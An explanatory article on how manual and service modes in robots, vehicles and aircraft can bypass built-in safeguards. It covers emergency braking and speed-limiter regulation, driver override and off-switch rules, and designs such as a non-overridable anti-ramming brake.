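# Manual fallback modes as a way around safeguards in autonomous systems

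## How a manual mode can remove a safeguard

A manual mode lets a person directly control a machine that otherwise selects its own actions. Self-driving cars, drones, factory robots and delivery robots commonly have one as a fallback. Many also have a service mode, which lifts limits meant for ordinary use so that developers, installers and repairers can work on the machine. AI coding agents, which write and run software for a user, have comparable settings. Makers build safeguards into all of these products to block or restrict certain actions. Examples include a top speed and a geofence, which is a software boundary that triggers a warning or stops a vehicle or drone from crossing it. If a safeguard works only in the autonomous mode, anyone who can switch to manual can do what the safeguard was meant to prevent, without breaking or hacking anything.

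### Why products keep a manual mode

Removing manual control would solve this, but it would be a bad idea for most products because autonomous machines still sometimes need human help. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that the Korean delivery platform's robots cover 99.2% of their distance in Seoul without human intervention. They travel more than 7,000 kilometres a month on their own, so at that rate people still have to help with about 56 kilometres a month. Somebody has to move a stalled machine off a crossing. A repairer has to turn a wheel without the robot driving off, and a tester may need to put the machine into the situations its software avoids. Where the law holds a human driver or operator responsible for what a machine does, that person needs some way to change what it does.

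NASA's *Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (2023) makes the principle a formal requirement for crewed spacecraft. The crew must be able to override high-level automation, including automatic aborts, whenever the switch to manual control will not itself cause a catastrophic event (roughly, one that kills or permanently disables someone aboard). Elsewhere in the standard, NASA acknowledges that it is hard to prove complex software free of hazardous behaviour, and that the crew and ground control will probably have more data than an automated abort system. As an exception, designers may leave out manual control of the flight path for roughly the first 100,000 feet of ascent if structural and thermal margins are so tight that a crew could only follow the computer's guidance anyway.

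The condition in the override rule applies at the moment of switching. After that, the crew largely decides how to use the controls, although the standard does require the system to survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator. This is reasonable for astronauts, who have trained for years and want to return safely, but much less obviously so for a rental customer or a contractor in his first week.

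### Three places for a safeguard

Whether a limit survives a takeover depends mostly on where the designers put it.

Many limits sit in the planner, the software that chooses actions. For example, a route planner may be built never to propose a path across a motorway. When a person takes over, that person chooses the actions instead, so the limit no longer applies. This is the only one of the three places where the safeguard is lost by default, without anyone deciding to remove it, which makes the loss easy to overlook.

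A limit can instead sit in a gate that every command must pass through on its way to the motors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general design. A human or software controller issues a command, and the gate uses the machine's current state to check whether the command is safe. The gate passes on a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe command it can find. It treats human and software commands the same way.

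A safeguard can also override a human operator. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A ground-collision system took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Automatic emergency braking in cars is a more ordinary safeguard on a human driver.

Experiments offer encouraging but thin evidence that a gate need not spoil manual control. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets. The same gate kept a human teleoperator from spilling them, made a mediocre learned controller safer and did not interfere with a good one. However, the teleoperation result was a qualitative demonstration without failure rates. In *Safety with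 Agency* (2025), a driving study in a motorsport setting, a gate that made small, smooth corrections improved safety over unassisted driving without reducing the drivers' sense of being in control.

A manual mode removes a gate when designers wire the manual controls around it or give it an off switch, and they sometimes have good reason to. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that a failure of shared power, memory or position estimates can disable the controller and its safeguards together. If a failed sensor causes the gate to classify every movement as dangerous, the person needs a way past it. NASA's standard allows manual control to go either through the ordinary flight control system or around it. The minimum version bypasses only the automated guidance. The most robust version gives the crew an independent flight control system, which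 also bypasses failures in the ordinary one.

The remaining place for a safeguard is the hardware, such as a motor that cannot physically exceed a certain speed or an interlock that physically blocks a beam. The classic case is a pair of radiation therapy machines, the Therac-20 and its successor, the Therac-25. According to Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, the Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, while the Therac-25 relied more on software for the same functions. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, both machines contained the same software error, and the Therac-20's interlocks mitigated the consequences. The Therac-25 gave six people massive overdoses of radiation.

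A hardware limit that works independently of software applies in every mode, but it also applies in every place. A motor too weak to reach 15 kilometres per hour can't reach it on the test track either. Such limits are also rarer than one might hope. In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson observes that software often replaces hardware backups in safety-critical systems and often controls the ones that remain. A hardware limit controlled by software may still depend on the mode.

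### The union rule

Computer security has a convenient notation for the consequences. In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) attach permissions to job roles instead of individuals. A user with several active roles has the union of their permissions, which is everything that at least one of the roles allows.

Modes behave in much the same way. A machine is usually in only one mode at a time, but a person who can switch between modes can use each in turn. Write M(p) for the set of modes that person p can enter, and A(m) for the set of actions that mode m allows. Then what p can do with the product is

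R(p) = ⋃ A(m), taken over every mode m in M(p).

A product prevents a particular misuse by a person only if every mode that person can enter blocks it. If the autonomous mode blocks 99 out of 100 possible misuses and the manual mode blocks none, someone with access to both modes can still carry out all 100, and improving the autonomous mode will not reduce that number.

A designer can change two terms in the formula. Controlling who can enter the manual mode changes M(p), and limiting what the mode permits changes A(m).

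The union counts only single actions. Sandhu and colleagues put the control of sequences outside their model, but sequences matter here too. A person might manually place a machine somewhere its autonomous mode was never meant to start from, even though every individual step is allowed. The rule is therefore good at finding holes, but a system that passes it may still have some.

### Limits for the machine's sake and limits for other people's

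Some limits should stop applying when a person takes over, because they exist only to make up for a weakness of the machine that a competent person may not share. Other limits protect people nearby or the public, and they serve the same purpose whoever is in control.

Pavement delivery robots provide examples of both. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that a Serve Robotics robot went through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026 after three of its sensors failed simultaneously. Serve responded by slowing its robots near bus shelters. That limit compensates for poor detection of glass, so a worker walking beside the robot, who can see the shelter, hardly needs it. San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots* describes rules under consideration in San Jose that could cover how fast robots may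 travel and in which parts of the city. Pedestrians, by contrast, need a speed rule to apply even when a human is controlling the robot.

However, a limit that can safely be lifted for an operator standing on the pavement may be just as necessary for a remote one. Two days after the Serve crash, a robot from another firm, Coco Robotics, hit a different Chicago shelter while a person was steering it. By the company's account, muted light made the glass hard to detect through the robot's sensors, and a remote operator decided to go around a post by way of the shelter. Remote operators see the surroundings through the robot's own cameras, according to the City of Boston's page about these devices, so they share many of its blind spots.

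A single boundary on a map can both compensate for a weakness in perception and protect people. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* describes a crash in Tallinn in October 2026. A robot entered a crossing on a red light, and a city bus braked sharply and hit it. Up to nine passengers were injured. Starship blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the lights, and routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. Whether that boundary should also bind a human operator depends on whether the operator can see the light. The map alone doesn't show this, so designers would do well to record the reason for each limit alongside it.

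### Who takes over, and what can go wrong

The person who takes over may be an outsider with no right to use the controls, such as a thief or vandal, or an authorised person who means harm. Probably far more often, it is an authorised person who is in a hurry to finish the job and sees the safeguard as an obstacle.

Passwords, keys and paired controllers shrink M(p) for outsiders, but they don't restrict an employee who holds the key. For a malicious employee, the limits have to be built into the manual mode itself. Training and reminders can work only on employees who are hurried rather than malicious. After its crash, Coco gave operators additional training and clearer guidance that its robots should never go through bus shelters. That is sensible, but it leaves the rule in the operator's memory, which is not one of the three places above.

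Designers can err by letting misuse through or by causing a lockout, in which a safeguard keeps out a person who has good reason to take control. Hobbs and colleagues discuss a similar trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. The right balance varies a great deal by product. Lift doors can reopen when nobody is there because the passengers lose only a few seconds. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. A pilot told the researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which helps explain that ranking.

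Pilots can switch the system off, which is a deactivation, or interrupt a single manoeuvre while it stays on, which is an override. The difference matters because a safeguard that permits no override gives people a reason to deactivate it. Excessive lockouts can therefore lead to misuse.

### An invented example: a delivery robot with a joystick

This example uses an invented delivery robot that weighs 90 kilograms and can reach 15 kilometres per hour. *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026) describes a real one that weighs less than 100 kilograms and has the same top speed. In autonomous mode, the invented robot travels at up to 6 kilometres per hour, stops for people in its path and stays inside a map boundary. The boundary covers the district where the city permits robots, except for one junction where the cameras misread the signals. Remote operators, street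 crews with handheld controllers and workshop technicians can all switch the robot to a joystick mode.

In the first version, all three limits are in the planner, but the joystick sends its commands straight to the motors, bypassing them. By the union rule, anyone with a working controller can therefore drive a 90-kilogram vehicle at 15 kilometres per hour, with no automatic stop for people and no limit on where it goes.

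The speed cap protects pedestrians, and at a given speed the robot hits just as hard when a human is driving. At 15 kilometres per hour it has 6.25 times as much kinetic energy as at 6. So a gate or the motor controller should enforce the cap for both remote operators and street crews. Technicians need full speed to test the drive, but they can have it in a service mode that works only while the robot is on a test stand with its wheels off the ground.

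Lifting the speed cap would also make the stop-for-people rule ineffective. Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is braking deceleration. If a is 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs about 0.7 metres to stop from 6 kilometres per hour and about 4.3 metres from 15. A rule that brakes for anyone within 1.5 metres works at the lower speed, but at the higher speed the robot would hit the person before it could stop, even with the rule still switched on.

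The robot's stop rule applies to everybody partly because the robot, unlike a street worker, cannot tell a pedestrian waving it past from one about to step out. The rule also creates a real risk of lockout. If the robot is stuck across a wheelchair ramp and people gather to look, the rule holds it there because they have gathered. A street worker standing beside the robot should therefore be able to override the rule and move it at a crawl. A remote operator has a narrow view and a delayed connection, so they should not be able to override the rule and may have to send someone.

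The map boundary combines two limits that need to be treated separately. The city sets the edge of the permitted district, so that limit should still apply when someone drives the robot with a joystick, except that a robot already outside must be able to move back in. The junction is excluded because of the cameras, so that limit can be lifted for a street worker who is looking at the traffic light. It should stay in place for remote operators unless their video reliably shows the light.

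NASA's condition about the switch applies here too. If a robot stops halfway across a road to wait for an operator to connect, the handover itself creates a hazard. If the autonomous mode is still working, the robot should finish crossing before it hands over control.

With these changes, a thief who finds a controller can only drive the robot slowly within the district, and it still brakes for people. A malicious street worker could do slightly more, because the override would let him nudge someone at a crawl, but that risk is probably worth accepting to clear the ramp. A worker in a hurry at the end of a long shift will be tempted to use the workshop's full-speed setting, but it doesn't work on the pavement.

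## Emergency braking and speed limiters that drivers can override

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is probably the most widespread automated check on human drivers. It applies the vehicle's brakes when the driver is about to hit something. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a notice from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary pledge to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. Engineers generally design AEB so that the driver can override it, and regulators disagree about how easy that should be.

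### From detection to braking

Cameras, often combined with radar, measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. A car travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) towards a stationary van 60 metres away has a time to collision of three seconds.

As the calculated time to a crash falls, the system first warns the driver, usually with a sound and a symbol. If the driver doesn't react, it brakes. If the driver brakes too gently, it adds force. Patrick Seiniger, who works on these systems at Germany's federal highway research institute, writes in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles* that braking typically starts one to two seconds before the calculated crash.

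Automatic emergency braking deliberately acts late because the system cannot reliably tell what the driver intends and usually doesn't know the whole scene. A driver closing fast on a slow car may be about to change lanes, and an emergency stop at that moment would endanger the traffic behind. Seiniger argues that automatic braking becomes safe once the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. That point comes about one second before impact for cars and about two seconds for trucks, more or less regardless of speed.

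But the time needed to stop does grow with speed. Stopping distance is v²/2a, as with the delivery robot, so braking for a stationary obstacle has to begin while the time to collision is at least v/2a. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, assumed peak braking of 0.9 g in a case study described by the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2024). At that deceleration, and ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force, a car that starts braking one second before impact can stop from about 64 km/h. Braking has to start about 1.3 seconds before impact at 80 km/h and about 1.6 seconds before at 100 km/h.

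So above roughly 64 km/h a designer has to choose between a car that waits until steering is hopeless and hits the obstacle at a reduced speed, and one that brakes while the driver might still have swerved. The American standard, FMVSS 127, pushes designers towards early braking. In its tests with a stationary car ahead, the car must avoid contact at up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h when a robot also presses the brake pedal. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records the objection from Honda, Nissan and other manufacturers that this would make cars brake when evasive steering was still possible. NHTSA kept the requirement, pointing to a tested car that had avoided contact on nearly every run. In its later answer to the manufacturers' petitions, it added that this car sold for less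 than the market average.

I think both sides raised valid concerns, but about different risks. The test results show that a car can stop in time on a track when a crash is coming, but not how often the same car would brake when no crash was coming.

NHTSA tests for false alarms when a vehicle drives over a steel plate in the road and when it drives between two parked cars, but it describes these tests as a minimum that cannot cover every case.

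### Override with the driver's own controls

The earlier a system brakes, the more a driver needs a way to override it. UNECE's *Regulation No 131 of the Economic Commission for Europe* (2014), a United Nations vehicle rule that the EU applies, requires that truck and bus drivers be able to interrupt emergency braking through any positive action that shows awareness of the situation, such as flooring the accelerator or operating the indicator. The manufacturer must give the testing authority a list of the actions that count.

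Steering or accelerating to cancel emergency braking is an override in the strict sense, because the system stays on and will brake for the next threat. A second and a half is too little time to find a button, but a driver who disagrees with the braking is probably already steering or accelerating. However, the vehicle has to treat a pedal or steering movement as a sign that the driver is aware of the threat, and a driver who panics and presses the accelerator by mistake makes the same movement.

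People often trace the driver's right to override these systems to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Article 8 requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times, and Article 13 requires the driver to be in a position to perform every necessary manoeuvre. Under paragraph 5bis of Article 8, in force since March 2016, a system that influences driving satisfies both articles if it meets the international vehicle regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a compliant automated driving system is in use.

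Despite its strict reputation, the Convention therefore does not require an override in a system that meets the UN regulations. For trucks, Regulation 131 itself requires one. The United States never joined the Convention, so its regulator could decide the matter independently.

FMVSS 127 largely leaves manufacturers to decide whether drivers can override automatic emergency braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* neither requires nor prohibits override by pedal or steering wheel. In the track tests, after the warning, the tester fully releases the accelerator within half a second, unless cruise control is on, and steers as little as possible. A car could therefore pass whether or not it would have stopped braking for a driver who kept pressing the accelerator.

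### The American ban on an off switch

FMVSS 127 is strict about deactivation. Clause S5.4.2 bars manufacturers from providing a control that turns automatic emergency braking off or weakens it below the performance requirements.

Clause S5.4.2.1 makes an exception for the police by letting manufacturers provide a securely activated off control, which they may enable only in vehicles that a law enforcement agency owns. NHTSA allowed this because officers sometimes use their cars to disable a suspect's vehicle, and because they drive in tight formation in escorts and processions. In the notation of the union rule, the exception shrinks M(p), the set of modes a person can enter, but leaves the mode itself as permissive as before. It therefore depends on someone removing the control before the car is resold, which NHTSA "anticipates" will happen.

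Ambulances and fire engines got no such exception. NHTSA argued that their owners already have enough freedom to modify them. Other vehicle owners have this freedom too, because the federal ban on disabling safety equipment applies to manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses, but not to owners working on their own vehicles.

Clause S5.4.2.2 permits AEB deactivation in low-range four-wheel drive, when the driver selects a tow mode, or when another system that would interfere with AEB is active. There are good reasons for all three exceptions. For example, hard automatic braking with an unbraked trailer can make the vehicle jackknife, and a snowplough can block the sensors. In its explanation of the rule, NHTSA said it expected cars to check for a trailer connection and switch AEB off automatically, but the clause only requires the driver to select tow mode.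 If a manufacturer relies on that permission and the car never checks for a trailer, any driver can turn AEB off by selecting tow mode without one.

The Alliance raised a similar problem with electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. In a car where turning off stability control also disables AEB, a driver who wants to disable AEB might turn off stability control and lose both. NHTSA replied that manufacturers decide whether to link the two, and that the harm would be limited because AEB turns back on when the driver next starts the car.

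Under clause S5.4.3, AEB must return to its original default mode, which meets the standard, at each new ignition cycle. The only exception is for a car that the driver left in low-range four-wheel drive, because a mechanical control may select that mode and the car cannot reset it electrically. Automatic return works well for drivers who forget to turn AEB back on and for irritated drivers who would otherwise switch it off once and leave it off for years, but it does not stop someone who plans to misuse the car on a single journey.

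### Do drivers need the switch?

Manufacturers wanted an ordinary off switch with safeguards against accidental use. They pointed to UN Regulation 152, the equivalent rule for cars, under which drivers can turn the system off with at least two deliberate actions and it comes back on at each ignition. They listed situations in which AEB might misfire, including racetracks, off-road driving, parades, supporting cycling races, and carrying a kayak that overhangs the windscreen. A dealers' association added that only 59% of respondents to a *Consumer Reports* survey were satisfied with their AEB.

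NHTSA rejected the objection, saying that false braking was an engineering problem for manufacturers to solve and that a well-designed system would detect the kayak and deactivate itself. The standard does require a car to monitor itself continuously for malfunctions, including blocked sensors, and to show a warning light when it finds one or reduces its own performance. But a system that misreads an overhanging kayak as an obstacle may also fail to recognise it as a kayak, which would leave the driver with a lockout and no guaranteed way around it.

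Volkswagen supplied the best evidence on how drivers use an AEB off switch. Its data covered more than 30,000 European vehicles and more than 12 million trips. Drivers deactivated AEB more than ten times in only 0.2% of the vehicles (about 60), and they deactivated it on fewer than 0.005% of trips (about 600). If both figures are right, those 60 or so vehicles account for practically all of the deactivations.

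The manufacturers concluded that a switch would reduce safety very little. NHTSA answered that American roads and drivers differ from European ones and that nobody had shown the figures would apply in the United States. Both points are true, but the difference would have to be enormous to turn 0.005% into a serious problem. A better objection is that the data also weaken the case for the switch, since drivers who almost never use it would hardly miss it. An average over 12 million ordinary trips also gives no information about the rare person who wants to hit somebody.

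### A deadline that may move to 2031

None of these clauses binds manufacturers yet. The standard applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The Alliance challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). In March 2026, the Department of Transportation had told the court that it was preparing a two-year delay.

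NHTSA formally proposed that delay on 24 November 2026. The proposal, described in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, would move the main deadline to September 2031 and the deadline for small manufacturers to September 2032. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

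In 2024, NHTSA called the technology mature, but its administrator now says progress has been slower than expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA's announcement lists no change to the off-switch clauses, but the agency is asking for data on false braking, the manufacturers' main argument for having a switch.

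Nearly every new vehicle in the United States has automatic emergency braking, but no rule yet requires it to stay on. A suppliers' association told NHTSA that drivers can disable it in many existing vehicles.

### Trucks: a timer and a traffic law

Unlike FMVSS 127, the 2014 version of Regulation 131 allows an off switch on trucks and buses, provided that a warning light stays on while the system is off and that the system turns back on at the next ignition. The regulation's introduction adds that false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off.

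Turning the system back on at each new ignition cycle is reasonable for a car that makes short trips, but much less so for a long-distance truck. EU rules let truckers drive for up to four and a half hours before a break. A driver who turned the system off when leaving the depot could spend a whole morning on the motorway without it, and longer if the engine kept running through the break.

The revised regulation considerably shortens the time the system can stay off. According to IGARR's *Draft change to the UN Regulation No. 131* (2022), a notice from a Brussels-based group, the revision restricts the conditions for switching the system off and requires it to reactivate after 15 minutes. A driver would have to switch it off 18 times to keep it off for four and a half hours. A determined driver could do that, but no one could leave it off that long through neglect. The change doesn't affect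 a driver with a real reason to switch it off, such as a few minutes of manoeuvring around a building site.

The change was a response to the number of trucks running into the back of queues. According to studies from six European countries cited by IGARR, rear-end crashes involving heavy vehicles killed more than 1,000 people from 2016 to 2018. In over half of those crashes, a truck ran into a vehicle that was stationary or had just stopped. By Seiniger's timetable, the new version became mandatory for new types of truck in September 2025 and will apply to all newly registered trucks from September 2028.

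For many years, older trucks will still have switches that turn off emergency braking. Germany addressed this through traffic law, banning truck drivers in 2024 from switching the system off above 30 km/h. The German Federal Ministry of Transport's *emergency braking systems*, written before the ban, describes research on when switching the system off made sense in real traffic and whether it should turn back on automatically.

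The ban applies to the driver but doesn't change the truck, so a driver at 80 km/h can still switch the system off. In terms of the union rule, the set of possible actions is unchanged, but some of them now carry a penalty. That penalty should influence a professional driver who wants to keep a licence and a job, especially if investigators can tell after a crash whether the system was on. It is irrelevant to someone who has stolen the truck. The ban also covered the existing fleet immediately, which a construction rule for new trucks cannot do.

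### The Berlin attack

On 19 December 2016 an attacker shot a truck driver, took his vehicle and drove it into a Christmas market on Breitscheidplatz in Berlin. The attack killed twelve people, including the truck driver, and a thirteenth died from his injuries years later. The truck stopped after about 70 to 80 metres.

Before the end of that month, the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcasters NDR and WDR, citing the investigation, reported that the automatic braking system had stopped the truck. Other outlets quickly added that it had saved lives. The killing, the hijacking and the truck's path are established, but the public learned of the brakes' role through press reports about what investigators had found. The claim that the system saved lives is a further inference, because it depends on how far the attacker would otherwise have driven.

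If the system did brake in Berlin, it may well have reacted to a solid object or to the impact itself, and not to the people in front of the truck. The version of Regulation 131 then in force dealt with collisions with vehicles ahead, and Seiniger's comparison of the two versions shows that it did not require braking for pedestrians. Even in his tests of 2021 equipment, trucks did little to protect pedestrians.

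A system built to Regulation 131 has to let the driver interrupt emergency braking, for example by flooring the accelerator. So if automatic braking ended the attack, the driver could have overridden it but didn't, perhaps because he didn't know how it worked. That is some evidence that a safeguard drivers can override can still stop an attacker who is new to the vehicle. The next attacker may know how to override it, which is the main argument for braking that a driver cannot override.

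### Speed limiters that yield

Intelligent speed assistance compares a vehicle's speed with the local limit, which it gets from a camera reading road signs, a digital map or both. Some versions only warn the driver, while others make the accelerator pedal push back against the driver's foot or reduce engine power.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2024. The system must not prevent drivers from exceeding the indicated speed, so they can always override it by pressing harder on the accelerator. Drivers must also be able to switch it off, but it turns back on the next time someone starts the vehicle.

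The case for letting drivers override the system is weaker for speed limiters than for emergency braking. When AEB is wrong, the driver often has information the system lacks, such as an intention to change lanes. A speed limit exists largely to protect other people, and it applies however well the driver judges the road. Drivers still need an override, because a limiter can misread a sign or rely on an outdated map and hold a car to 30 km/h on a motorway. But the same press of the pedal lets a driver ignore a correct limit.

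In August 2022, New York City began fitting speed limiters to 50 municipal vehicles, with a button that let the driver exceed the limit briefly. The drivers were city employees, who had less freedom to object than private owners and knew that their employer could see how they drove. A private owner with the European version isn't monitored this way and can turn the whole system off. A brief override is therefore easier to justify in a managed fleet than an off switch is in a private car.

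Some American states have begun to require limiters for drivers who would probably override a voluntary one. Virginia and Washington passed such laws in 2025. Virginia's took effect in July 2026 and lets courts order a limiter for people convicted of certain serious speeding offences. Washington's starts in 2029 and covers drivers who have lost their licences for speeding or reckless driving and want to drive again. It allows them to exceed the limit a few times a month.

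A small override allowance of that kind is a sensible compromise. It helps a driver when the map is wrong or an emergency comes up, and it runs out quickly for anyone who treats it as permission to speed. The remaining gap is that the limiter is installed in a car, so a repeat speeder under a court order to use one can still borrow a relative's car that has none, and only the law deters them from doing so.

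## Limits that drivers and pilots cannot override

A limit that stays in force under human control, and that the driver cannot cancel, is the most direct way to stop a driver who is trying to hit someone. In the notation of the union rule, it removes an action from A(m) for the manual mode, so it blocks that action whether the driver is a thief, an attacker or a confused owner. It also blocks a driver who correctly judges that the machine is wrong, so designers have to keep it very narrow.

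Atkins (2009), in *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, proposes that the human operator keep ultimate authority until the risk becomes grave, and that the automation then take over only to return the vehicle to a safe state. The system has to monitor the vehicle continuously, predict the risk a few moments ahead and plan an escape. It should warn the operator if there is time and step in just before the risk becomes grave, though most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as grave.

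### The Amok Safety Lock

In 2019 engineers at IAV, a German vehicle technology company, presented a prototype meant to stop deliberate attacks on pedestrians. *Amok Safety Lock (ASL)*, by Graciano, Kvesic and colleagues, starts with past attacks, in which drivers accelerated while steering at people and kept going after the first collision. Stopping the car is therefore worthwhile even when it comes too late for the first person hit.

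The prototype monitors both pedals and the steering wheel. It uses road markings, kerbs and precise positioning to work out whether the car is on the road, and it tracks nearby pedestrians, assuming that each will keep moving at the same speed. It then uses the car's dynamics to calculate which ground the car will cross whatever the driver does, which it will cross if the driver changes nothing, and which it could still reach. Finally, it searches for a path past the pedestrians. It treats people standing closer together than roughly the width of the car as one group, because the car cannot pass between them.

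It brakes only if all of these conditions hold:

- The car has left the road.
- Its speed is between 10 and 80 km/h.
- It is heading for at least one pedestrian, and the last path that avoids everyone is about to disappear.
- The driver is neither braking nor steering away.

The conditions mostly protect ordinary drivers from being overridden. The minimum speed exempts a driver who brushes against a pedestrian while inching through a crowd. A driver who tries to avoid the collision keeps control even if the attempt is too weak to succeed. The prototype also intervenes only if the car has left the road, which rules out nearly all normal driving but means it does not protect people standing in the roadway.

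When the conditions hold, the car brakes to a standstill, sounds its horn and flashes its lights, and the driver can't cancel any of it. Pressing the accelerator can cancel ordinary emergency braking. But in the IAV design, carrying on towards the pedestrians is the evidence of danger, so it would make no sense to let the accelerator release the brakes. Drivers can prevent the braking before it starts by making any real attempt to avoid the collision.

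IAV tested the prototype in simulation and in a real car with virtual pedestrians. Software fed a simulated road and pedestrians to virtual sensors, and the test driver saw the same scene on a display fixed to the windscreen. The prototype ran on a laptop and operated the car's real brakes. In one published run, the driver kept accelerating towards a virtual pedestrian, but the car slowed to a standstill, stalling the engine.

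The run is good evidence that the system can take control from the driver, but much weaker evidence about when it would do so on a real street, because a virtual sensor detects a virtual pedestrian exactly where the software put one. Graciano and colleagues acknowledge that they largely left out faulty sensor data and that it must be dealt with before deployment, and they don't report how often the system brakes wrongly.

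Vehicle regulations did not allow such a system in 2019. Graciano and colleagues propose that the law should permit a machine to overrule a driver only within three bounds:

- **Vehicle states.** The system may act only when the vehicle is in a defined condition. At a minimum all the necessary sensors must be working, and the law might also exclude vehicles towing a trailer.
- **Actions.** It may take over only specific tasks, starting with slowing down. Steering could follow later.
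- **Circumstances.** It may act only in highly critical situations with an explicit danger to human life close to the vehicle.

Restricting the actions is probably the most valuable of these rules, because a mistaken stop leaves the car stationary, while mistaken steering could send it into somebody. The rule about working sensors is the hardest to satisfy, because a car can easily detect a dead camera but has more trouble detecting one that registers with high confidence a person who isn't there.

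### Thousands of wrongful stops for every attack

Vehicle attacks are rare relative to how much people drive. Mineta Transportation Institute's *Rising Vehicle Ramming Threats Pose Ongoing Continuing Risk, New Report Warns* (2025) counts 85 vehicle rammings and 56 resulting deaths in the United States since 2012, or about six attacks and four deaths a year. Fourteen of those deaths were from one attack in New Orleans in January 2025.

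Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Suppose every vehicle had a brake of this kind, and that it wrongly stopped a car once per 100 million miles. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would be wrongly stopped about once in 8,000 years, but there would be 33,000 wrongful stops a year across the country. Even if the system caught every attack, only about one activation in 5,500 would be in response to a real one.

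That ratio looks fatal, but a wrongful stop usually does far less harm than an attack. The 85 American attacks killed about 0.66 people each on average, and many injured far more. Most wrongful stops would cause a fright, and some would cause a rear-end collision. How many would kill somebody is unknown, so take one in 10,000 as an illustration. The system then does more good than harm, counting deaths alone, if

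m × e × h < B

where m is the miles driven in a year, e is the number of wrongful stops per mile, h is the number of deaths per wrongful stop and B is the number of deaths prevented in a year. With m at 3.3 trillion, h at 1/10,000 and B at 4, the system breaks even at about one wrongful stop per 80 million miles. So at one per 100 million miles it would kill 3.3 people a year to save four, which is a poor return on taking control away from every driver in the country.

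One wrongful stop per billion miles would be a reasonable ceiling. It would mean 3,300 wrongful stops a year and about one death every three years, so the system would still prevent far more deaths than it caused even if it stopped only half of the deaths from attacks. If wrongful stops were ten times as deadly, the ceiling would have to be one per ten billion miles.

A manufacturer could measure how often the system would brake wrongly before giving it any control over the brakes. It could run the software silently in customers' cars and record each time it would have braked. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of wrongful braking is below one per billion miles would take about three billion miles without a wrongful decision to brake. A million cars each driving 12,000 miles a year would cover that in three months.

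Conditions that cause two errors at once can raise the rate of wrongful stops by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that in any mile the system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly concluding that the car has left the road, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly seeing a pedestrian it cannot avoid. If the two errors are independent, both occur in the same mile about once per billion miles, which meets the ceiling. But low sun can hide the kerb and create a phantom pedestrian in the same camera. If one in a hundred false "off the road" readings comes with a phantom pedestrian, the rate rises to one per million miles, or 3.3 million wrongful stops a year.

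Checking the driver's behaviour also doesn't prevent false alarms when the sensors detect a pedestrian who isn't there. The check works well when the pedestrian is real, because nearly every honest driver will brake or swerve. A driver who sees an empty car park has no reason to do either, so their behaviour looks the same as an attacker's. The sensor errors that IAV left out of its tests are therefore the ones most likely to determine the false-alarm rate.

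The calculation also has to include cheaper protection. Bruce Butterworth, who co-wrote the Mineta Transportation Institute study, says that keeping vehicles away from well-publicised gatherings is effective. Bollards stop old cars as well as new ones without braking cars elsewhere, but they can't be installed along every pavement.

### A limit on pedal errors

International law already includes a much more modest limit on drivers, UN Regulation 175, which deals with those who press the accelerator when they mean to brake. According to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely to do this as other generations, and seven out of eight cases in British crash data involve automatics.

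Japan proposed the rule in September 2022. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022) records that the question of overriding the driver came up immediately in the UN working party. Germany's expert said that such systems would need regulation because they might do this. The representative of the carmakers' international body said that regulators had not yet accepted overriding the driver, even in emergency braking. France's expert asked about false positives. The rule nevertheless took effect in June 2025, and the United Nations (2024) lists 59 parties to it.

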